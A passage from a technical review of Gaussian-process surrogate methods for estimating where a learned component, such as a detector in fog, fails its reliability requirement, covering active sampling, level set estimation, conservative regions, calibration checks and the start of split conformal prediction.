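Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, tried fitting an initial surrogate to conditions drawn at random from normal operation, then using it to choose further trials from the same pool. Nearly all the first trials fell where failures are rare. The resulting surrogates were so poor that the later trials could not correct them, and the method gave no reasonable estimates.

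Another popular rule picks the condition with the smallest |μ(x) − t|/σ(x). Vořechovský (2025), in *Reliability analysis of performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, criticises this rule because, when the list of candidates is dense, it keeps choosing points on a boundary that earlier trials have already located.

Moran and Morato (2026), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, found that none of the common rules works well on every problem. Their method lists the conditions that best trade off high uncertainty against closeness to the predicted boundary, then chooses from that list. The adaptive versions, one of which gradually shifts from exploring to refining the boundary, met every error target within the trial budget. However, both criteria are computed from the surrogate, so a missed failure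 pocket scores badly on both, because the surrogate's uncertainty is low there and its predicted boundary is far away.

### Does exploration guarantee discovery?

Defenders of active sampling can reply that a well-designed rule never stops exploring, so it must eventually find every pocket. Renganathan and Booth (2026) guarantee continued exploration in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. In round n, each new trial is drawn at random from normal operating conditions with probability 0.3·n^(−γ), for some γ between 0 and 1. This probability shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the total number of random draws grows without limit.

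The guarantee provides little assurance at a realistic budget. With γ = 0.5, five initial random trials and 100 rounds of five trials each, the engineers run 505 trials, of which about 33 are random. If conditions are uniformly distributed, those 33 miss the dip with probability 0.51. Reaching the 149 random draws needed for a 95% chance of hitting the dip takes nearly 12,000 trials. For the six-dimensional cube of side 0.2, the same chance takes about 1.2 billion trials.

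Rules that raise the weight on uncertainty over time have the same weakness. For Straddle to consider x = 0.62 in the example, the engineers would have to raise its multiplier from 1.96 to at least 13. If the multiplier grew like √(2 ln n), where n is the number of trials, it would reach 13 after about 10³⁶ trials. Starting with a very large multiplier would solve this, but the rule would then mostly choose the most uncertain condition, which amounts to spreading trials evenly.

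The defenders' best evidence is Renganathan and Booth's test on the Herbie function, a smooth surface with two inputs and four separate failure regions. The five initial trials missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 trials. Together the regions cover only 0.2% of the space, so purely random sampling would need about 6,000 trials for a 95% chance of hitting a given region of average size.

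The method did so much better because the simulator returns a number that rises gradually towards each failure region. Pass-or-fail results at p = 0.97 don't reveal a nearby dip in this way. Engineers may recover some of this advantage by recording a graded result, such as how far a detector's box is from the true position. Vořechovský reports that using numerical results instead of pass-or-fail labels greatly improved the choice of trials. The network's confidence is a riskier substitute, since the spacecraft network's confidence stayed high while its errors were large.

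### Reserving trials and searching for failures

The simplest remedy is to choose some trials without using the surrogate. If engineers divide the range into 150 equal slices and place one of their 500 trials at random in each, at least two land in any interval 0.02 wide. About three land in the dip, but three trials spread over it all pass about a quarter of the time. This method works for any kernel, but engineers have to assume a minimum size for the failure region, and with six operating conditions that size has to be large.

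Vořechovský keeps a set of exploration points in shells at increasing distances from typical operation, because a failure region could appear anywhere. But before choosing a trial, the method discards every candidate whose reported standard deviation is smaller than its distance from the predicted boundary. At x = 0.62, in the dip, the Matérn-5/2 kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.041 and a distance of 0.53, so the method would discard the candidate. With the rougher Matérn-1/2 kernel, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the candidate stays. Exploration points protect against a wrong surrogate only if that surrogate's estimates are not used to discard them.

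Adversarial search looks for failures directly, by changing a scene until the component makes a mistake. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that made the classifier give a particular wrong label. Their random search succeeded in 78% of attempts for the median object and label, and a search that followed estimated gradients succeeded in 92%. The task was easy because most poses fooled the classifier anyway. Local search needs a score that worsens as the search approaches a failure. But p(x) is flat until x is within 0.01 of the dip's centre, so pass rates could not guide a search towards the dip from farther away.

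Engineers cannot conclude that there are no failures just because a search found none. They also cannot use the share of the search's trials that failed as a failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures.

Retraining a model on its failures does not necessarily remove similar ones. Alcorn and colleagues retrained a classifier on its failures, which cut its error rate on random poses of the same objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On new objects of the same kinds, it was still wrong 89.2% of the time. In an artificial problem, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 misclassified points to a training set of 100,000, and their search could still find an error near every correctly classified point.

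### Methods for functions with jumps

Some simulators switch abruptly between two kinds of behaviour, and a smooth GP tends to blur the switch. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) instead use a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a dividing surface between two classes. Their method generates many candidate points along the current surface, runs the simulator on a well-spread subset and refits the surface.

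Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted conditions that are truly acceptable with the share of acceptable conditions that the method accepts. One test predicts which of two valleys a rolling ball comes to rest in, given its speed, friction and bounce. A GP with the Straddle rule never reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 runs, while the classifiers did. On a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, the GP method did not reach 0.95 from any starting design. The new method was the only one to reach 0.99 in a noticeable share of repetitions.

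This is good evidence for using a classifier when a simulator has a long, sharp boundary. We can conclude less from it about GPs with a link function, because the GPs in these tests modelled the simulator's numerical output instead of its pass-or-fail labels. The simulators were also deterministic, and Betti and colleagues leave noisy outcomes to future work. A detector with p = 0.97 produces scattered failures even where it meets the requirement, and a classifier could mistake them for small failing regions.

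The method also has no specific way to find a new pocket. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that it refines the parts of the boundary that the initial trials found, and that there is no obvious reason it would find a separate part. On one very curved boundary, random sampling was the best method early on, so they suggest a larger initial sample if engineers expect a complicated shape. A high F1 score does not rule out a missed pocket either. In the running example, a surrogate that accepts the whole range, including the dip, scores 0.99.

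### Two-stage designs

Booth and Renganathan divide the trials between two tasks. In the first stage, they look for the failure boundary until the estimated failure probability stops changing noticeably. In the second, they draw a very large sample of normal operating conditions and run the simulator at those where the surrogate is least sure whether the system fails. They measure this by the entropy

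−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

where q is the surrogate's probability of failure. Entropy is highest at q = 0.5 and zero when the surrogate is certain.

On three of four test functions, this gave more accurate failure probabilities than using the whole budget on the boundary, and on the fourth the two were about equal. For one of the functions, which has flat regions with a steep drop between them, they used a deep GP. They then applied the method to a simulated aircraft wing with seven inputs, carrying out the full 500-run procedure twice, from different starting designs. The two estimates of the failure probability were 0.000337 and 0.000343.

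The method assumes that the first stage has found every important failure region. Entropy is near zero in a missed region, so the second stage does not sample there. A missed region also leaves the estimated failure probability stable, and the first stage ends when that estimate is stable. The stopping rule also requires a minimum number of observed failures, but these can all come from regions already found.

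Agreement between two repetitions suggests that random variation in the estimate is small, but both can miss the same failure region. In seven dimensions, 1,000 uniformly random runs have only a 1.3% chance of hitting a given cube of side 0.2. A region that small may hardly affect the overall failure probability, which is what Booth and Renganathan set out to estimate. It matters much more if a component will operate inside it for a long time.

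### Importance sampling that corrects the surrogate

Importance sampling runs more trials where failures seem likely, then weights the results to correct for this. If conditions in service have density r(x) and engineers draw trials from density q(x), each result gets the weight r(x)/q(x). The weighted failure rate equals the true rate on average, as long as q(x) is positive wherever failures occur.

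A surrogate can reduce the random error of this estimate. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails at x and 0 otherwise, and let S(x) be the surrogate's prediction of F(x). Then

failure probability = E_r[S(x)] + E_q[(F(x) − S(x)) · r(x)/q(x)].

Engineers can compute the first term from millions of surrogate predictions because each takes little compute. The second term uses real trials to correct the surrogate's mistakes. Renganathan and Booth estimate both terms while using the surrogate to choose q(x). On the Herbie function, their estimate settled near the true value of 0.00199 after about 100 trials. An earlier method based on the same idea, but without guaranteed exploration, consistently overestimated that value. The new result improves markedly on their 2025 comparison, where standard importance sampling gave the most variable results.

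The correction only works on trials that the surrogate was not trained on. A GP fitted to exact results reproduces those results, so F(x) − S(x) is zero at every trial in its training data. Renganathan and Booth compute the correction from their accumulated trials, most of which also trained the surrogate, so at most the newest batch can contribute. Their claim that the combined estimate is unbiased therefore needs the extra condition that the correction uses separate trials. They also warn that jumps in the simulator's output can violate the theory's assumptions and slow convergence.

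Even an unbiased estimate can mislead in a single campaign. Suppose that, with the earlier budget of 505 trials, 33 of them random, the system always fails in a pocket containing 2% of conditions, and none of the other 472 trials falls there. If the engineers keep this plan fixed, the random trials miss the pocket in 51% of campaigns, so the pocket adds nothing to the estimate and the engineers see no sign of it. In the remaining campaigns, each hit adds 1/33, or about 0.03, so the estimate overstates the pocket's contribution by at least half. The average contribution over all campaigns is still the correct 0.02.

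## Error in the region declared acceptable

When testing misses a pocket of conditions where the component fails, the engineers accept those conditions along with the ones around them. Common ways of measuring the error in a region can give very different estimates of how serious this is.

### Five measures of the same mistakes

In this example, fog density ranges from 0 to 1. The detector passes 97% of trials up to a density of 0.88, except in the dip at 0.62. Beyond 0.88, the pass rate p(x) falls by 0.01 for every 0.01 increase in density, so it crosses τ = 0.95 at a density of 0.90. The truly acceptable region therefore runs from 0 to 0.90, except for a gap between 0.6103 and 0.6297. In service, 90% of use is spread evenly over densities below 0.5 and the other 10% evenly over densities above 0.5.

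Three surrogates make different mistakes. Surrogate A places the dense-fog boundary correctly but misses the dip. Surrogate B finds the dip but accepts densities up to 0.93. Surrogate C also finds the dip but accepts nothing above 0.85.

| Measure | A: misses the dip | B: accepts up to 0.93 | C: accepts up to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the wrongly accepted region | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Total misclassified volume | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
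| Wrongly accepted volume, weighted by use | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Worst shortfall below τ | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Boundary distance | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The total misclassified volume includes conditions that the surrogate wrongly rejects. The weighted volume is the share of use that falls in the wrongly accepted region. The worst shortfall is the largest value of τ − p(x) in that region. The boundary distance, also called the Hausdorff distance, is the greatest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other.

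Of the two surrogates that accept too much, A is better than B by the first three measures but more than 20 times worse by the fourth. With more operating conditions, a pocket's volume can be far smaller still without reducing its worst shortfall. The weighted volume is a suitable measure when a component's conditions change between images, but the worst shortfall is more suitable if the component may stay at a single condition.

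*Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (Shekhar and Javidi, 2019) uses a two-sided version of the fourth measure, taking the largest distance between the function and the threshold at any misclassified condition. By this measure, C has an error of 0.02. A wrongly rejected condition can add an error of at most 0.05 here, because p(x) cannot exceed 1.

Boundary distance is harder to interpret. It is large for A, but it would be just as large for a surrogate that rejected a thin strip of acceptable conditions far from any true boundary. It also changes if engineers compare the regions instead of their boundaries. The distance between A's accepted region and the true one is only 0.01, because every point in the dip is within 0.01 of an acceptable condition.

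Azzimonti, Bect and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying uncertainties on excursion sets under a Gaussian random field prior*, use distance to measure uncertainty about a region. They draw many curves from the surrogate's posterior, find the region above the threshold for each curve, and compute how far every condition is from that region. The more these distances vary between curves, the less certain the region is. Engineers could measure distances to the failing region instead, which would make the measure more sensitive to pockets of failure. From a density of 0.5, the nearest failing density is 0.11 away if the dip exists and 0.40 away if it does not. But if the surrogate's posterior excludes the dip, none of the sampled curves will contain it.

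### From a band to a region

A simultaneous band gives engineers a way to avoid false acceptance altogether. Let l(x) and u(x) be its lower and upper edges, and accept only the conditions where l(x) ≥ τ. If the band contains p at every condition, then every accepted condition has

p(x) ≥ l(x) ≥ τ,

and the wrongly accepted region is empty. A band with 95% coverage therefore leads to no false acceptance in at least 95% of test campaigns. Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman (2022), in *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals*, prove this and point out that earlier users of such bands had drawn the conclusion without attaching a probability to it.

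The main theorem adds an outer region, where u(x) ≥ τ. Conditions outside it fail the requirement, and those between the inner and outer regions remain undecided. The probability that the true region lies between the inner and outer regions at all thresholds simultaneously is exactly the coverage of the band. It cannot be higher because, if l(x) is above p(x) at some x, any threshold between the two values puts x in the inner region although x does not belong there. A similar argument applies if u(x) is below p(x).

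Engineers can therefore look at the results before choosing τ, or report regions for 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 together, without lowering the confidence level. If they only care about one threshold, the band is stricter than necessary. For example, a lower edge of 0.992 where p(x) is 0.99 is an error in the band, but accepting x is still correct.

The theorem assumes the band's coverage. Ren and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression for the probability of severe illness in hospital patients, a model whose form rules out narrow pockets. A GP band with the usual shortcut of β = 2 missed part of the function in 27% of simulated data sets on average, and regions built from it would have the same failure rate across all thresholds. A band with valid coverage can be too wide. If its lower edge is below 0.95 everywhere, the accepted region is empty, which avoids false acceptance but leaves nowhere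 to use the component.

### What pointwise intervals promise

Separate 95% intervals at each condition can leave a high chance of wrongly accepting at least one condition. Suppose the detector's success probability is just below the required 0.95 at 50 conditions, and engineers test each condition independently. At each one, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval lies above the true probability in 2.5% of campaigns, which leads engineers to accept the condition wrongly. The chance of accepting at least one of the 50 is then about 1 − 0.975⁵⁰ = 72%.

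A GP's errors at neighbouring conditions are correlated, which reduces the chance that the accepted region includes a failing condition but does not remove it. *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2016) fits a GP to 10 exact values of a function of one variable and accepts every condition with at least a 95% posterior probability of being above the threshold. Under the GP's own posterior, the whole accepted region has a probability of only 0.87 of lying inside the true one, so the shortfall is there even when the kernel is right.

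If each accepted condition has at most a 5% posterior probability of failing the requirement, the expected volume of wrongly accepted conditions is at most 5% of the accepted region. In this example it was much smaller, about 0.0006 of the range, so most errors were tiny.

### Regions that depend only on the boundary

With enough data, noise can only cause mistakes near the true boundary, because elsewhere p(x) is too far from τ. Sommerfeld, Sain and Schwartzman (2015), in *Confidence regions for excursion sets in asymptotically Gaussian random fields*, use this to avoid paying for a full band. From an estimate m(x) with standard error e(x), they build two nested regions:

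inner region: m(x) − a·e(x) ≥ τ

outer region: m(x) + a·e(x) ≥ τ.

Let G(x) be the normal process that the standardised error approaches as data accumulate, and let a be the multiplier on the standard error that sets the inner and outer estimated regions. The probability that the true region lies between them provably tends to the probability that |G(x)| ≤ a everywhere on the true boundary. In the fog example, that boundary has three points. If the errors there are independent, a = 2.39 gives 95%, while a band over 100 independent conditions needs a multiplier of 3.47 for the same probability.

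Nobody knows the true boundary, so Sommerfeld and colleagues use the estimated one. They find *a* by multiplying the residuals by random normal numbers many times and recording the largest result on the boundary each time. If the surrogate has missed the dip, the estimated boundary has one point instead of three, and *a* would be 1.96.

The theorem treats the function as fixed and the data as repeatedly sampled, with no prior. It requires p to be continuous and to equal τ only on the boundary, so p cannot be exactly 0.95 over a whole range of conditions. The standardised error must also approach a normal process with mean zero, jointly across all conditions. This is plausible in the paper's application, which compares 29 simulated years from each of two periods to find where North America will warm by more than 2°C, because every location on the map has its own data. If a surrogate smooths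 over a dip in p, its bias can grow relative to its standard error, and then the theorem does not apply.

The coverage also holds only in the limit of large samples. Ren and colleagues report that the method fell short of its stated coverage in simulations with samples as small as those in the climate data.

### Choosing trials to find the region

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) gave an algorithm that chooses both the trials and the region. It works on a finite list of candidate conditions and uses GP intervals of the form μ(x) ± βσ(x).

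1. Compute the interval for each undecided candidate, keeping only the part that agrees with its earlier intervals.
2. Accept the candidate if its lower end is above τ − ε, and reject it if its upper end is below τ + ε, where ε is a tolerance.
3. For each remaining candidate, take the smaller of the distances by which its interval extends above and below τ. Run the next trial where this number is largest.
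4. Stop when no candidate is undecided.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate the algorithm misclassifies has a success probability p(x) within ε of the threshold τ. Unlike the volume measures, this guarantee limits how far an accepted condition can fall below τ. With τ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the algorithm may accept a condition where p(x) is 0.93. Engineers who cannot allow that can run it with a threshold of 0.97, but it may then reject conditions where p(x) is as high as 0.99.

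A limit on the number of trials follows from the maximum information gain γ. Scale the function so that its prior variance is 1, and let λ be the noise variance. The posterior variances at the tested conditions, each taken just before its trial, add up to at most 2γ / ln(1 + 1/λ). The algorithm only tests a candidate if βσ(x) is at least ε, so each trial adds at least ε²/β² to that sum. It must therefore stop by the time the number of trials n reaches

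n = 2β²γ / (ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)).

Both β and γ grow with n, so the limit exists only if β²γ grows more slowly than n. Even then, the limit may be too high to be useful. It is about 1.4 million trials when λ = 0.25, γ = 50, ε = 0.02 and β = 3, and the theorem requires a larger β than this for 100 candidates.

Gotovos and colleagues assume that the function is drawn from a GP with a known kernel and that the noise is normal with known variance. Their probability of 1 − δ is therefore an average over functions from the prior. The counting argument does not need the prior. If engineers take β from the bound for a fixed function of limited RKHS norm, the same algorithm has a guarantee for that function, but they must assume the norm limit instead of the prior. Either way, the guarantee covers only the listed candidates. If the list contains 0.61 and 0.63 but nothing between them, the algorithm can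 miss the whole dip and still meet its guarantee.

### Continuous spaces and stopping rules

To cover the gaps between candidates, Shekhar and Javidi divide the space into cells and split those near the boundary into smaller ones. They accept a cell only if the lower bound at its centre, minus an allowance for variation within the cell, is at least τ. This allowance serves the same purpose as a Lipschitz constant multiplied by the cell's size, but they calculate it from the kernel, so an overly smooth kernel makes it too small.

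Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, mention learned components directly, with image brightness and camera angle as examples of operating conditions. Their algorithm tests the condition with the largest value of

σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − τ|).

The ε in the denominator keeps the method from testing the same boundary point repeatedly. After enough trials, the probability is at least 2Φ(β) − 1 that the method either classifies a given condition correctly or leaves it undecided with a true value within 2ε of τ. For β = 1.96, this lower bound is 95%. The method works in continuous space, but the guarantee applies to each condition separately, so it does not show that the whole accepted region is safe.

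*An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop testing. The method assigns each candidate in a finite list the label with the highest posterior probability: above τ, below τ, or within ε/2 of τ (too close to call). The chance that any label is wrong is at most the sum of each label's probability of being wrong, so testing can stop once that sum falls below, say, 0.05.

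The rule also gives a lower limit on the F1 score. If it accepts 90 candidates and marks 5 as too close, the score is at least 180/185, or about 0.97, with the same probability.

The sum depends only on the surrogate's posterior. Suppose again that the engineers know f exactly at 0.60 and 0.64 and use the Matérn-5/2 kernel. At x = 0.62, the requirement is 13 posterior standard deviations below the mean. If 0.62 is on the list, it adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to the sum, and the rule can stop the campaign with the dip inside the accepted region.

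*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest of these guarantees, for spaces with many dimensions. The method fits separate GPs in small boxes, called trust regions, that follow the predicted boundary. It uses a global GP to cover the rest of the space and to identify candidate locations for new boxes. The method was at least as accurate as its competitors on most of eight problems with 10 to 1,000 inputs.

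Its guarantee applies to one condition at a time and only outside the boxes. Ngo and colleagues defend both limits by arguing that a guarantee for the entire continuous space offers no clear way to analyse accuracy on a finite test set, and that the boxes fill a negligible volume. This defence is reasonable for scoring a classifier but much less satisfactory for a safety case, where the claim covers a whole region, including the area near its boundary, where wrong acceptances are most likely.

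| Method | Where the guarantee applies | What it covers | Source of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld and colleagues | Continuous space | Whole region, in the limit | Repeated data from a fixed function |
| Gotovos and colleagues | Finite list | All candidates together | GP prior and noise |
| Shekhar and Javidi | Continuous space | All conditions together | GP prior and noise |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2024 | Continuous space | One condition at a time | GP posterior |
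| Ishibashi and colleagues | Finite list | All candidates together | GP posterior |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous space outside the boxes | One condition at a time | GP prior and noise |

### A lower limit on the number of conditions

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, prove that no algorithm can find the region from a few tests in the worst case if engineers assume only Hölder continuity and have no prior. They study the set where f equals τ. An acceptable answer must contain that whole set and no point where f differs from τ by more than ε. They prefer this criterion because f can be far from τ at misclassified points even when the misclassified volume is small.

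For functions with Hölder exponent α in d dimensions (α = 1 for Lipschitz functions), every deterministic algorithm needs at least a constant times ε^(−d/α) evaluations in the worst case, even if it receives exact values and chooses each condition based on earlier results.

The proof constructs a function with a bump where no test was run. This version uses a Lipschitz constant L and measures distance by the largest difference in any one condition.

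1. A pyramid-shaped bump of height 2ε with slope L extends 2ε/L from its centre in each direction. About (L/4ε)^d such bumps fit side by side in the space.
2. Run the algorithm on a flat function equal to τ everywhere. Every result is τ.
3. If there are fewer tests than places for bumps, at least one place has no test inside it. Put a bump there.
4. Run the algorithm on the new function. It again gets τ every time, so it makes the same choices and returns the same answer.
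5. For the flat function, the answer must contain the whole space. For the function with the bump, it must leave out the peak, which is 2ε above τ. One answer cannot do both.

Choosing tests adaptively does not help, because identical results give the algorithm no information for choosing the next test. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, there are 25 possible places for a pocket with one operating condition, 625 with two and about 244 million with six. With L = 67 and one condition, there are 1,675 places, which is roughly the number of exact values needed to rule out every pocket in the running example.

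Pass-or-fail trials give less information than exact values, so they cannot make the problem easier. If the number of conditions engineers test is less than half the number of places, at least one place has more than a 50% chance of going untested, even if they choose the conditions at random.

A regular grid achieves this rate, up to a constant factor. Stronger smoothness assumptions improve the rate. If the slope of f is also Lipschitz, the worst case requires on the order of ε^(−d/2) evaluations. For ε = 0.01 and six conditions, ignoring constants, that reduces the number of evaluations from 10¹² to 10⁶.

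### When few conditions are close to τ

The flat function in the proof is an extreme case because it equals τ everywhere. A margin condition excludes such functions by limiting how much of the space has p(x) near τ. A common form requires the volume where |p(x) − τ| ≤ t to be at most C·t^κ for small t, where C and κ are positive constants. If a surrogate's estimate is within e of p everywhere, it can only misclassify conditions where |p(x) − τ| ≤ e. For small e, the misclassified volume is therefore at most C·e^κ, a bound that shrinks faster as e decreases if κ is larger.

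At the dense-fog boundary, p crosses τ with a slope of 1, so the nearby volume is 2e and κ is 1. Halving the surrogate's error halves the limit on the misclassified volume there. If p were exactly 0.95 over a third of the range, no margin condition would hold, and the surrogate could misclassify that whole third even if its errors were tiny.

Bachoc and colleagues use a related condition that counts points instead of measuring volume. They ask how many points, spaced r apart, fit in the set where f is within r of τ. If that number grows no faster than r^(−D) as r shrinks, their algorithm for functions with Lipschitz slopes needs on the order of ε^(−D/2) evaluations. For any continuous function that crosses τ, D is at least d − 1, because the boundary is a surface of that dimension. With six conditions and ε = 0.01, the best case is 10⁵ evaluations instead of 10⁶, again ignoring constants,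 a gain they describe as slight.

A margin also doesn't reduce the number of evaluations needed to rule out pockets. For Lipschitz functions, the algorithm of Bachoc and colleagues halves every interval, tests the centre of each half, and discards the half if the value there differs from τ by more than L times the half's width. In the flat part of the range, the value differs from τ by 0.02, so the algorithm can start discarding intervals there after 126 evaluations if L = 1, but only after 8,190 if L = 67. The margin helps only after that point, because the algorithm can then concentrate on the boundary.

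### Conservative regions

Engineers who trust a GP posterior can use it to compute a conservative estimate of the acceptable region. At 95%, this is the largest region with at least a 95% posterior probability of lying entirely inside the true one, and so of containing no false acceptances. French and Sain (2013) and Bolin and Lindgren (2015) introduced this idea, and Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues extended it to the choice of trials.

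To make this computable, the method uses only regions made up of every condition whose own posterior probability of being acceptable is above some cutoff. It then searches for the lowest cutoff at which the joint probability reaches 95%, evaluating that probability at many points in the region. The table gives the results for the example with 10 exact values. The volumes are posterior averages over a range of length 1.

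| Cutoff at each condition | Probability of no false acceptance | Wrongly accepted volume | Wrongly rejected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.0006 | 0.168 |
| 0.987 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.187 |

Most of the increase in wrongly rejected volume here comes from raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.95. Going from a pointwise 95% to a joint 95% then adds only 0.019.

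Azzimonti and colleagues choose new trials to reduce the safe volume that the conservative region is expected to leave out. They tested this on a simulation of a nuclear storage facility with two inputs, the density of the plutonium oxide and the thickness of the water around it. A configuration counted as safe if its neutron multiplication factor was at most 0.92, below the critical value of 1. After 60 runs were added to an initial 15, the median volume wrongly rejected was 27% smaller with their method than with a standard method that minimises average prediction error. They repeated the test from ten starting designs, using a smoothed 50-by-50 grid of simulator runs as the truth.

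Another test used functions of two variables drawn from the GP model itself. After 80 added runs, the expected wrongly accepted volume was typically 0.016% of the accepted region, although the definition allows up to 5%. The expected wrongly rejected volume was 31% of the accepted region with the proposed method and 143% with the standard one. A conservative region can therefore leave out a lot of acceptable space even when the kernel is correct.

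These tests provide little evidence about whether the kernel is wrong, because the posterior probability treats the fitted kernel parameters as known and the drawn functions match the model by construction. In the example with exact values at 0.60 and 0.64, any practical conservative region would include the dip under the Matérn-5/2 kernel but exclude x = 0.62 under the Matérn-1/2 kernel, which gives that point a posterior probability of only 0.80 of being acceptable.

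### An interval for the overall failure probability

Sometimes engineers need a single probability of failure for the whole input space instead of a region. In *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, Sorokin and Rao (2023) derive a credible interval for that probability from the surrogate's classification errors. They treat the simulator's output as an exact draw from a Gaussian process and count the system as failing wherever that output reaches a limit. They also rescale the inputs so that the volume of any region equals the probability that inputs fall in it in service.

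Let q(x) be the posterior probability of failure at x. The surrogate predicts failure wherever q(x) is at least 0.5, and the volume of that region estimates the overall failure probability. The prediction at x is wrong with probability min(q(x), 1 − q(x)). Averaging this over the space gives the expected misclassified volume, M.

The estimate differs from the true failure probability by at most the misclassified volume. If M is the posterior mean of that volume, Markov's inequality implies that the volume exceeds 20M with a posterior probability of at most 5%. The estimate plus or minus 20M is therefore a credible interval with at least 95% posterior probability. The interval requires only the pointwise values of q, so it is much easier to compute than a joint probability over a region.

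Sorokin and Rao tried the interval on five test functions with one to six inputs and failure probabilities from 0.50 down to 0.0074. It contained the true value in all five cases, and the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the half-width. Much of that gap comes from using Markov's inequality, which doesn't take the shape of the distribution into account. They also estimated the probability that a simulated tsunami would exceed 3 metres, but the true probability is unknown. Five functions are too few to measure coverage, and Sorokin and Rao warn that the results depend heavily on the kernel, the prior mean and their parameters.

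For a component with random outcomes, engineers could define failure at x as p(x) < τ. The interval would then describe the share of conditions under which the component falls short of the requirement, not its failure rate. If the dip is the detector's only weakness, that share is 1.9%, while the detector's average failure rate is 3.7%. Engineers also cannot observe p(x) exactly, and Sorokin and Rao leave noisy simulations to future work.

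The slack in the interval gives limited protection against a missed dip. If M is 0.0005, the half-width is 0.01. When the surrogate is certain there is no dip, the conditions in the dip add nothing to M, but the estimate is too low by 0.019, so the interval excludes the true value. More trials would probably not correct this, because Sorokin and Rao draw new conditions in proportion to min(q(x), 1 − q(x)), which is almost zero throughout the dip.

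## Checking the surrogate on fresh data and conformal calibration

Engineers can check an accepted region without trusting the surrogate that produced it. They fix the region, then draw new conditions inside it at random, in the proportions they expect in service, and run one independent trial at each. If all 299 of 299 trials pass, they can say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over the region is below 1%, however rough p(x) is. This follows from the same calculation that gave 59 trials for a single condition.

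The dip at x = 0.62 adds only 0.67 percentage points to the average failure rate. A detector that never failed outside the dip would have a 13% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The engineers would then be right that its average failure rate is below 1%, but it would still fail 67% of the time at x = 0.62.

The detector in the running example fails more often, 3.7% of the time on average. To show that its average failure rate is below 5%, the engineers can run 1,000 fresh trials and allow at most 38 failures. This detector passes that test in 63% of campaigns. With 3,000 trials and a limit of 130 failures, it passes in 97%. More data makes the check more likely to accept the region with the dip, because the average failure rate meets the requirement.

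The engineers have to choose the region before they see the results. If they exclude a small area around each failure and recount the remaining trials, any component will appear to have no failures.

### Calibration plots, residuals and scores

Engineers can also use fresh trials to test the surrogate's predictions. For a calibration plot, they group the trials by predicted success probability and compare each group's pass rate with its average prediction. If the surrogate has missed the dip and predicts 0.97 everywhere, all the trials fall into one group, with an expected pass rate of 0.963. In 1,000 trials, the pass rate has a standard error of 0.006, close to the 0.007 gap, so the plot would probably not reveal the dip.

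Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, use a more detailed check for exact numerical outputs. At each fresh condition, they compute u, the probability the surrogate assigned to values at or below the true one. If the surrogate is well calibrated on average, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 0 and 1, the surrogate's intervals are too narrow, and if too many are near 0.5, the intervals are too wide.

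They summarise the result as the largest gap, over all levels, between a level and the share of u values below it. For an ordinary GP on six test functions, the average gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.24. A surrogate that was perfectly calibrated outside the dip but far too high inside it would have a gap of only 0.02.

Predictions can also be well calibrated without being useful. Pion and Vazquez give the example of a function that always equals c and a surrogate whose prediction at x is normal with mean c + Φ⁻¹(x) and standard deviation 1. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the values of u are exactly uniform too, even though the predicted mean ranges over all real numbers.

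Proper scores penalise both poor calibration and needless vagueness. A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. For pass-or-fail trials, a common choice is the log score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the surrogate gave the observed outcome. In the running example, predicting 0.97 everywhere gives an average penalty of 0.158, compared with 0.143 for predicting p(x) exactly. But engineers do not know that 0.143 is achievable, and can only compare the surrogates they have, which may all have missed the dip.

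Without fresh trials, engineers often use leave-one-out residuals,

(yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)) / σ₋ᵢ(xᵢ),

where μ₋ᵢ and σ₋ᵢ come from the surrogate fitted to every observation except the i-th. Leaving the observation out is essential for exact data. As Pion and Vazquez point out, a GP that reproduces its data has 100% coverage at the tested conditions, however bad it is elsewhere.

Leave-one-out residuals are misleading when active sampling has chosen the trial conditions. Suppose 450 of 500 trials lie close to the dense-fog boundary. Nine tenths of the residuals then come from near that boundary, where each omitted trial still has close neighbours to predict it from. They are a poor guide to the surrogate's error in the wide gaps between the other 50 trials. With an evenly spaced design, the residuals instead overstate the error, because removing a trial leaves a gap twice as wide as any in the full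 design.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors on separate data to set the width of the intervals. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the general method. A version for GPs works as follows:

1. Fit the surrogate to one part of the data and keep K other observations for calibration.
2. For each calibration observation, compute the score R = |y − μ(x)| / σ(x).
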